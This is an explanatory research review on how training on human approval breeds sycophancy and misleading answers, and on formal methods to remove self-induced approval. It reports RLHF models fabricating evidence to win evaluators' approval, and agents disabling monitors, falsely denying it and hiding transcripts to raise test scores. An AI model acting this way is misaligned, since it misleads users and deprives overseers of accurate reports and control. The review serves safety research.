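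For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained with two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
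|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the increase in approval was largely self-induced, as defined earlier. Some of the increase might have come from evaluators recognizing right answers more often, so the approval of wrong answers is the cleaner measure. Wen and colleagues calculated that measure only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first reading case, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing.

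After RLHF, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Afterward, it might support a wrong answer with made-up statistics or selected quotations. Programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some faulty programs passed all of those tests.

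Two checks strengthen the result. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. And when Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better.

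### The GPT-4o episode

In products, real users judge the responses, and the correct answer is often unknown. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

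The checks before release did not prevent it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the positive results.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns. The update had been trained on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in the trial. Several things changed at once, so OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The account still shows that a developer can add user approval to the training, see approval in testing and then have to withdraw the model.

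### How users rate distorting conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead to actions that did not fit the user's values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards.

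Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

Sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically, a user asked the assistant to confirm a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the assistant confirmed it, and the user built on the answer and asked again. Most of these conversations escalated. Agreement can therefore please users while also changing the beliefs they bring to the next answer and, eventually, to the rating.

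Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The share was well below average for conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values, and these transcripts often contained expressions of regret.

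The ratings therefore seem to reflect harm mainly when the user notices it. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to give a low rating to the assistant that confirmed it. Asking people whether they were influenced may not solve this, because in experiments on choice blindness, people often fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another.

People who come for validation may rate generously whatever answer they get, which could also explain the link between distortion and high ratings. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative answers to the same messages, so they could not rule this out. The ratings also covered whole conversations, came only from users who chose to give them, and may over-represent problem cases.

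A rating can also miss effects on other people. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that interacting with sycophantic models made people less willing to repair real conflicts.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would pass the users' preference on to the system it trains. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, such as a request for a moral verdict, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked its top-rated answer from increasingly large sets of these responses. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the sets grew. The reward model did not favor them as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it also did little to screen them out.

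### Agreement that training on approval did not create

Some sycophancy exists before a model trains on ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare 13 versions of open models, drawn from five families and different stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favor answers that judges prefer.

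Counting how often a model changes its answer mixes up two things: how firmly it held the answer and how strongly the user's claim affected it. Yao and colleagues separated them. The lead is the difference between the log-probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

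push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a base model starts with a lead of 2 and a user's claim produces a push of 2.5, the model switches. If further training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 4, the model keeps its answer, although the claim now affects it more. Counting only changed answers would make the further-trained model look more independent.

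Claims placed in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", affected every base model. The base models also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each pair of base and released models on each of four sets of questions. The direction was the same in both models in 196 of 200 cases. Later training changed the size of these effects but mostly kept their order.

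Giving in to an objection, by contrast, came mostly from later training. After a model answered, the researchers replied that they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether the model was sure, without giving a reason or another answer. The base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with later training gave them up more often than its base model, even when the researchers compared answers held equally firmly. The released models still gave up between 6 and 52 percent of the answers they held most firmly.

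This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, so preference training is not its only source. Preference training reduced it in the Tülu-3 family, where it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, but in the OLMo-2 family it grew at every stage.

Naming an alternative was even more effective. When the user replied to an answer with "I think the answer is X", the released models and their intermediate versions switched to X on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they switched on only 12 to 52 percent. Most of these models switched almost as often on firm answers as on uncertain ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception, switching on nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

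The main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, short exchanges and no reasoning before the answer, so the percentages may not apply to current frontier models. But the result limits what any correction to the ratings could achieve. Preference training can amplify agreement when agreement tends to come with high reward. A correction could reduce that amplification, but it would not remove the agreement a model had already learned from ordinary text or example answers.

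### Altered records and disabled monitors

Evidence about the recorded signal comes mainly from agents, AI systems that can run commands and change files. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent suppressed automatic alerts to the security team because it thought an earlier instruction not to send messages also applied to alerts. The other removed a monitor while making a program match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't.

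Both agents were doing routine engineering work. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the first agent's monitor kept recording findings that no longer reached anyone. The people responsible would have seen no alert, just as if nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched other processes without monitoring.

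In these incidents, the agents altered a channel of oversight other than training ratings, and the false denial also hid a fact that the user needed. The incidents differ from feedback tampering in the strict sense, since the reports do not indicate that either agent changed a rating used in training. Decoupled approval can reduce the incentive to tamper with ratings by collecting feedback about an action other than the one carried out, but it would not stop an agent from removing a monitor for some other reason.

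Other incidents in 2026 were more closely tied to scores. During a security test called ExploitGym, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents also tried to hide their transcripts, believing this would help their score. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* covers a separate case, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards after Reuters reported that agents had used a German wiki to cheat during tests.

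### Habit or strategy

A mechanic may agree with every customer because agreeable mechanics have always received higher ratings. Another may agree with a particular driver because he has worked out that she rewards it. The first agrees out of habit, while the second is deliberately seeking the driver's approval. They may behave alike until circumstances change. If the garage stops collecting ratings, the first will probably go on agreeing, but the second will no longer have a reason to.

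The distinction between habit and strategy matters for cancellation. A habit may have a steady effect on ratings, which a predictor could learn, but a system with a strategy could change its behavior once the predictor began to discount that effect.

The capitulation that Yao and colleagues measured looks like a habit. It was present before preference training, and when the user named an alternative, most of the models gave up firm answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment probably also acquired habits. They never interacted with the evaluators during RLHF, so they could not learn about them individually. They learned a style of argument or programming that earned reward and also misled people.

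Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary RLHF. The RLHF model may have had no internal sign of an intention to mislead, or the method may have missed a different kind of sign.

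The targeting that Williams and colleagues found is harder to classify as strategy or habit. The model's answer depended on who the user was, as a strategy would require, but a habit can also depend on cues. A model may learn to encourage users who show signs of dependence without representing the rating it will receive.

Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It often included a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases an openly harmful aim. Williams and colleagues compare this with motivated reasoning in people, who can construct elaborate justifications for what they already want to do. They also caution that written reasoning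 may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these passages do not prove intent.

The attempted cover-up during the ExploitGym test is better evidence of strategy, because the agents connected hiding their transcripts with a higher score. But the evidence for what they believed is their own words, and they acted this way in a test rather than in training on people's approval.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the October monitoring incidents, though it suggested that they might reflect "benign" over-persistence. Zorz reports that the company plans to compare paired situations, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activity. If agents remove an ordinary component as readily as a monitor when the instructions seem to call for it, they are probably following instructions too rigidly. Removing the monitor more often would suggest a tendency to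 evade oversight.

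## Defining the self-induced part of approval

An electric fish can cancel all sensory input that is time-locked to its own command, but a trainer who removed every effect of the system's answer on the rating would remove genuine oversight as well as the effect of flattery. A definition of self-induced approval therefore has to distinguish between two causal paths from the answer to the rating, one through the judge's assessment of the work and the other through the judge's vanity. Several research groups have developed parts of such a definition, mostly while working on other problems.

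### Effects measured against doing nothing

Wilkins and Stathis define the effect of an action as the difference between two futures. Let x be what the agent observes now, a its action and ∅ the null action. X′(a) is what the agent would observe next if it took action a, and E stands for the average:

δ(a|x) = E[X′(a)|x] − E[X′(∅)|x]

Whatever would have happened anyway appears in both terms and cancels out. In their example, an agent tries to move one step into the next space. The effect on its position is 1 if the space is free and 0 if it is occupied. If the space is free 70 percent of the time, the average effect is 0.7, which is wrong in every situation, so the formula uses the effect given x.

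An agent cannot act and do nothing at the same moment, so it has to estimate one of the two futures. Wilkins and Stathis train a neural network to predict how the observation will change, given the current observation and the action. To split up a change, they run the network twice, once with the real action and once with the null action. The null-action prediction is the external part, and the difference between the two predictions is the self-caused part. In the textbook account of reafference, outside events are whatever the forward model fails to predict. Here the network learns to predict outside events too, so its remaining error is not counted as an outside event. The method requires the agent to do nothing from time to time, because the network extrapolates from those occasions.

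They tried this in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and the null action applies no force. The network correctly treated gravity as external, unlike the forward model of the two-legged robot. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the network worked from images and separated the chicken's movement from that of the cars. In the third environment, the agent could turn its view while standing on a platform that also turned. When the two rotations were in opposite directions, they largely cancelled out in the image, but the network still estimated both. This was easier because the platform's color indicated its next turn. The main results are images and plotted curves without error scores, so it is hard to tell how accurate the separation was.

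The formula would apply to approval if X′ were the judge's next rating and the null action were silence. Wilkins and Stathis do not propose this, and their assumptions are harder to meet with people:

- **Parallel trends.** Outside events must have the same effect whatever the agent does. A phone call would violate this if it made the judge lose the thread of a long proof but did not change how the judge rates silence.
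- **Time independence.** The effect of an action must stay the same over time, but a compliment may please less at the tenth hearing.
- **No hidden confounders.** No unobserved factor may influence both the action and its apparent result. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes one in human feedback, where a user's objective can affect both the prompts the user writes and the judgments that follow. In the HH-RLHF dataset of human comparisons, the type of prompt and the objective are perfectly correlated, so the data alone cannot separate their effects.

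### Why flattery survives the subtraction

Even if all these assumptions held, subtracting the silence baseline would not remove flattery. Suppose a judge gives silence a score of 1. An honest answer gets 5 more points for its content. A flattering wrong answer gets 2 more for its content, because parts of it are useful, and 4 more because it praises the judge. Subtracting the baseline leaves the honest answer with 5 points and the flattering one with 6.

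| Output | Baseline | Content | Flattery | Rating | Rating minus baseline | With only the vanity path removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest answer | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Flattering wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

After subtraction, the honest answer has 5 points and the flattering one has 6, so the flattering answer still ranks higher. Different numbers would not change the order, because the baseline is the same whichever answer the system gives, and subtracting it lowers every score equally. Nervous systems that cancel reafference keep the input that would have arrived anyway. Here that input is 1 point for every answer, so the system would learn nothing from it.

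If the trainer removes only the effect that flattery has through the judge's vanity, the honest answer wins by 5 points to 2. To do this, the trainer has to know how the judge would have felt without the flattery.

### Natural reward evolution

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for an AI system to change a person who evaluates it. The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of reinforcement learning in terms of states, actions and rewards. The reward function is ordinarily fixed, but in this model it depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

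The natural reward evolution is the way θ would develop if the system always took the null action. Because the future is uncertain, it is a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states:

natural reward evolution = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the system does nothing)

A system influences a person if its behavior changes the probabilities of what the person will come to favor. Suppose a user has a 30 percent chance of coming to favor a new tax within a year without a news assistant, and a 60 percent chance with one. The assistant has influenced the user, whether or not the tax is a good idea.

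This resembles the reafferent effect, since both definitions compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But Wilkins and Stathis measure a change in what the agent observes, whereas Carroll and colleagues measure a change in the evaluator. Flattery can cause both changes, because it puts the evaluator in a better mood, which raises the rating the agent observes.

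What counts as doing nothing is also less clear with people. Wilkins and Stathis answer an earlier objection, that even doing nothing affects what the agent sees, by attributing any such effect to the environment. This makes sense for a chicken standing still. But a judge who asks a question and gets no reply may be annoyed, and the rating of 1 for silence may partly reflect that annoyance. If the system had never existed, the judge might have asked a colleague instead, so silence and absence are different baselines. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice and recommend particular caution about influence in settings where defining inaction is especially hard.

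### Path-specific objectives

The natural reward evolution describes what the judge would have been like without the system. Next, that judge rates the system's actual answer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) provides a general way to do this.

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A designer who wanted to reward a recommendation system for giving users the right beliefs would have to decide which beliefs were right. Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the system's incentive to control users' beliefs. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that mark the agent's decisions and rewards and have arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only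 if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the action could not affect the delicate part. The trainer estimates what state that part would have been in under a default action, holds it there in the calculation, and lets everything else respond to the real action. If the judge's mood is the delicate part and silence is the default, the value of an answer is

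value = rating(answer, mood after silence) − rating(silence, mood after silence)

The flattering answer scores (1 + 2) − 1 = 2, and the honest answer scores (1 + 5) − 1 = 5. The effects of content and mood need not be additive. If a pleased judge doubled the credit for content, the flattering answer would still score 2, because the calculation uses the mood of a judge who has heard no flattery.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short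 way. Likewise, a system whose answers were scored as if the judge's mood were what it would be after silence would gain nothing by pleasing the judge, but it would have no reason to avoid a good answer that happened to please.

### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive to influence someone does not always remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues simulated systems that recommended ten kinds of article to ten kinds of user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations used the service more. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but left the systems free to build loyalty. They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed otherwise: simulating random recommendations, assuming that each user came to like their favorite topic slightly more, and freezing preferences at their starting values.

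All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with comparable accuracy and less than 15 percent added training time. But preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm.

The same limit would apply to sycophancy that a model learned before any training on ratings, as in the base models that Yao and colleagues tested. That sycophancy could still influence judges after the reward for flattery was removed.

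The path-specific effect is also difficult to estimate. An experiment can in principle identify it for a single step, but over several steps even an ideal experiment generally cannot. For example, a system's first answer influences the user's second question, which then affects both the task and the user's mood. The calculation would have to keep the first answer's effect on the question when judging the work but ignore it when judging the mood, and no real conversation contains both versions of the question. Trainers can do the calculation in a simulation, or make further assumptions about how people would have behaved. They also need a way to observe mood or belief, and they must decide which parts of a person to call delicate. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a complicated ethical decision.

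Later work has applied similar ideas to narrower problems. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that optimizes one step at a time but includes an overseer's approval, which can reflect later consequences. It uses the same test for chains of arrows to prove that the agent, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent does have an incentive to control the approval of its current action, so the proof does not rule out flattery within a single answer.

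Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, separate good and bad paths of influence on the model. They want a model's reports to respond to evidence but not to pressure, phrasing or prestige. In their benchmark, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence or as pressure depending only on how reliable the user is said to be. Their method compares the model's report with the one it would have given in the same context without the pressure. This could make a model less likely to give in to a mistaken judge, but it does not correct the judge's ratings.

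### Learning a goal that the learner can steer

A system may also act on what it has learned about people's wants while it is still learning, which lets it influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine, so a child who wants a high score would prefer to hear "banker".

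A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right goal and the learner's experience serves only as evidence about those facts. If μ is a possible state of the world and R a possible goal, then

P(R | experience) = the sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | experience)

Suppose the parents agree with each other, but the child doesn't know which career they favor. Asking either one then reveals a fact that the child cannot change, so the process is uninfluenceable.

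A process has the weaker property of being unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change the goal it should expect, on average, to end up with. If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is 50 percent whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot make that answer more likely. The process is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

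An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose side depends on a coin flip. Before the flip, the player can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory. The chance that white's victory is rewarded remains 50 percent, so the process is unriggable. But the player now earns the reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

Their remedy is to use a counterfactual. A system told to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope in an hour has an incentive to write the note itself. This incentive is removed if the system is told instead to pursue the goal the person would have written had the system never been switched on, because writing a different note would not change that goal.

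Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy in a small grid world. They trained a standard agent, which adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and a counterfactual agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say. They scored both agents by the mother's answer and subtracted 0.1 for each move.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
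|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Went to ask the mother, though it already knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoided asking and went for the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, equally likely | Asked the father because he was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying for oversight. The agent knew what answer it would get if it asked, but its official goal was still half banking until it did. By its own accounting, it therefore did better if it was never instructed. A system with several possible reviewers could do something similar by sending its work to the most lenient one or avoiding review.

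In an uninfluenceable process, a rating would count only as evidence of standards the judge already had. Praise obtained by flattery would then be weak evidence, so a system would gain little from flattering the judge. But Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing manipulation therefore conflicts with letting designers correct a system's goal when they discover a mistake.

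### When the judge ought to change

Good teaching influences people, but all these proposals seem to treat influence on the judge as something to remove. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that a program is correct because it passes two simple tests, and an honest answer explains a bug that the tests miss. The judge would have scored the answer only 1 point above the baseline before understanding the explanation, but scores it 5 points above afterward. If the trainer treats everything in the judge's mind as delicate, the calculation uses the judge's old beliefs and leaves the answer with 1 point. The flattering wrong answer from the earlier example has 2 points, so it again scores higher than the honest one.

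Holding the judge's mood fixed while letting the judge's understanding change would restore the 5 points. This fits the definition of genuine oversight, which requires an informed judge. But a misleading argument also works through understanding. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, teachers and editors accepted wrong answers supported by made-up statistics. The trainer therefore has to separate true explanations from persuasive false ones, though their effects on the judge's thinking may look much the same.

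Developers also change raters on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes randomized experiments that tried to make people's choices fit the assumptions of a training algorithm. Some participants learned to compare short stretches of behavior by total reward, and others by regret, which measures how far the behavior fell short of the best available. Other experiments changed the wording of the question. Few people would call it manipulation to teach a rater what a question means, but here the developers chose the lesson and could check its effect against a control group. A system trained on the approval of raters it teaches would be rewarded for teaching them whatever raises its score.

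The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly calls for models of human values that capture change through growth, reflection and deliberation. A model that treated every change in a judge as contamination would fail both requirements. For example, it might keep using the standards a student held before taking a course.

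Carroll and colleagues explain why a formal model cannot settle which changes are legitimate. In one of their examples, Bob hates conspiracy theories but would love them if an AI system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would side with the original Bob. If Bob instead hated exercise but would love it after a few weeks of encouragement, the numbers in the model could be exactly the same, yet many people would side with the later Bob because the numbers stand for something different.

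### Eight objectives for a changing person

If a person's standards can change, a trainer has to choose whether to use the ones the person held at the start, at the end, or at some point in between. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
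|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections that the person had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for improving on that development |
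| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not change their development | Often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | The person in a state that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluator the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

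Bob's case shows how real-time reward can encourage a system to change the person rating it. When the system first exposes him to conspiracy theories, he rates the exposure at −100. The exposure changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so over any longer period the system does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person would give a higher average reward than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

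Final reward is worse in this respect because it ignores the original Bob's −100. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual form of RLHF for language models similar to this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it. By then, the answer may have influenced their judgment, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Using the person's initial standards can still lead to unwanted change, even though it seems to remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI assistant encourages him to pursue this ambition. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved. The natural shifts objective gives the same result if Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues compare Farquhar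 and colleagues' method to this objective.

Shortening the system's planning horizon helps in some cases. A system that looks only one step ahead cannot carry out a long campaign of persuasion, and it has less time to benefit from any influence it gains. But it also overlooks the later costs of its actions. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a short-sighted system always chooses clickbait, which pleases the user at first but then destroys their trust. A system that plans further ahead avoids it.

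The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a policy only if every version of the person who could result would consider it at least as good as inaction:

expected reward under θ with the system ≥ expected reward under θ with inaction, for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, it then chooses one for which no alternative would be better for some versions of the person without being worse for others. This allows beneficial influence, such as a lesson that both the student and the later graduate would welcome. However, any version of the person can veto a policy. The original Bob would veto every conspiracy theory, which seems right, but a Bob who hates exercise would also veto the encouragement. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should perhaps reconsider building the system.

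### Limits on influence instead of a ban

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD is too conservative and would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose to limit it. Their main limit compares a person's expected preferences under the AI system with those under a baseline:

influence at time t = distance between expected preferences with the system and with the baseline

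The influence at each step must stay below one limit, and its total over time below another. Influence can be measured against a baseline other than inaction. In education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. An AI tutor would then have zero influence if it changed a student exactly as a good human tutor would.

This answers part of the teaching objection, but the result now depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were a human flatterer, an assistant that flattered no more than that person would also have an influence of zero. The limit applies to the size of a change, not its quality, so a large correction could exceed it while a small deception stayed within it. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the measure of distance or the limits, and they have not tested the framework experimentally.

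They add other conditions that could help. One is that the person should endorse the outcome at the end. Used alone, this has the same weakness as final reward, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Another is that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. This would distinguish the explanation of the software bug, which reduces the judge's error, from the made-up statistics, which increase it. It covers only factual errors and requires reliable evidence about the facts.

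Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a different reason. People often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which past or future self to serve, so AI systems may be able to do so too. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better method of learning from feedback could avoid this choice by finding a person's one true reward function. Such a method would have to correct for every bias in human feedback, or put people in an ideal state of knowledge and calm before asking for their feedback.

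Genuine oversight, as defined earlier, is a privileged reward in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because it gives authority to the judge's informed and unmanipulated standards. Someone therefore has to decide what a judge should know and which kinds of influence count as manipulation. This is easiest when the dispute is factual. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, one could use a log of the tool's error to establish what the user needed to know before rating the assistant. But if an assistant persuades a user to become a vegetarian and the user then rates its recipes higher, one can't determine from a log whether the new standards are better than the old ones.

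## Subtracting a predicted bias from the reward

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that it probably does. Muscle can shrink without exercise, but it cannot become fat. If an answer that agrees with the user gets a higher rating than one that corrects the mistake, the extra points are self-induced, because agreeing made the answer worse. The trainer doesn't have to decide which of the judge's changing standards should count. A trainer could estimate the extra points and subtract them, much as an electric fish's negative image cancels the effect of its own pulse.

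*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how much to subtract from the reward. The paper derives the amount from the mathematics of RLHF and doesn't make the comparison with the fish.

### When training increases agreement

Let x be a prompt that reveals a false belief and y a possible answer. A(x, y) is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. RLHF usually maximizes the average score minus a charge for moving away from the starting model. The optimization pressure, β, sets how much the score counts relative to that charge. If training finds the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is

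new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of agreeing answers then changes by

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when, among the answers the starting model would give, agreement tends to come with a high value of e^(βr). Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

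change in agreement = p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and p₀ is the share that correct. The average of e^(βr) is m₁ over the agreeing answers and m₀ over the correcting ones.

With β = 1, a starting model that agrees with the mistake half the time, and rewards of 2 for agreeing and 1 for correcting, m₁ is e², or 7.39, m₀ is e, or 2.72, and Z is their average, 5.05. The change is 0.5 × 0.5 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 5.05 = 0.23, so agreement rises from 50 to 73 percent. Doubling β would raise it to 88 percent. Agreement rises less if the starting model knows the facts well, because p₁p₀ is close to zero. If the model agreed with the mistake only 1 percent of the time, the same rewards at β = 1 would raise that to less than 3 percent.

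Under weak pressure, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. Under stronger pressure, a few answers with very high scores can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5, perhaps because it explains the mistake unusually well. Corrections then average 0.5. If half the answers agree at the start, that share rises to 51 percent at β = 0.2 but falls to 15 percent at β = 1. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high scores could raise agreement even when corrections have the higher average, so a trainer who compares only average scores may predict the wrong direction.

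### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues then look for a model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Many models would meet this condition, including the starting model itself. They choose the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that only one such model exists and that ordinary RLHF would produce it from a corrected reward:

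corrected reward = r(x, y) − λA(x, y)

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀))

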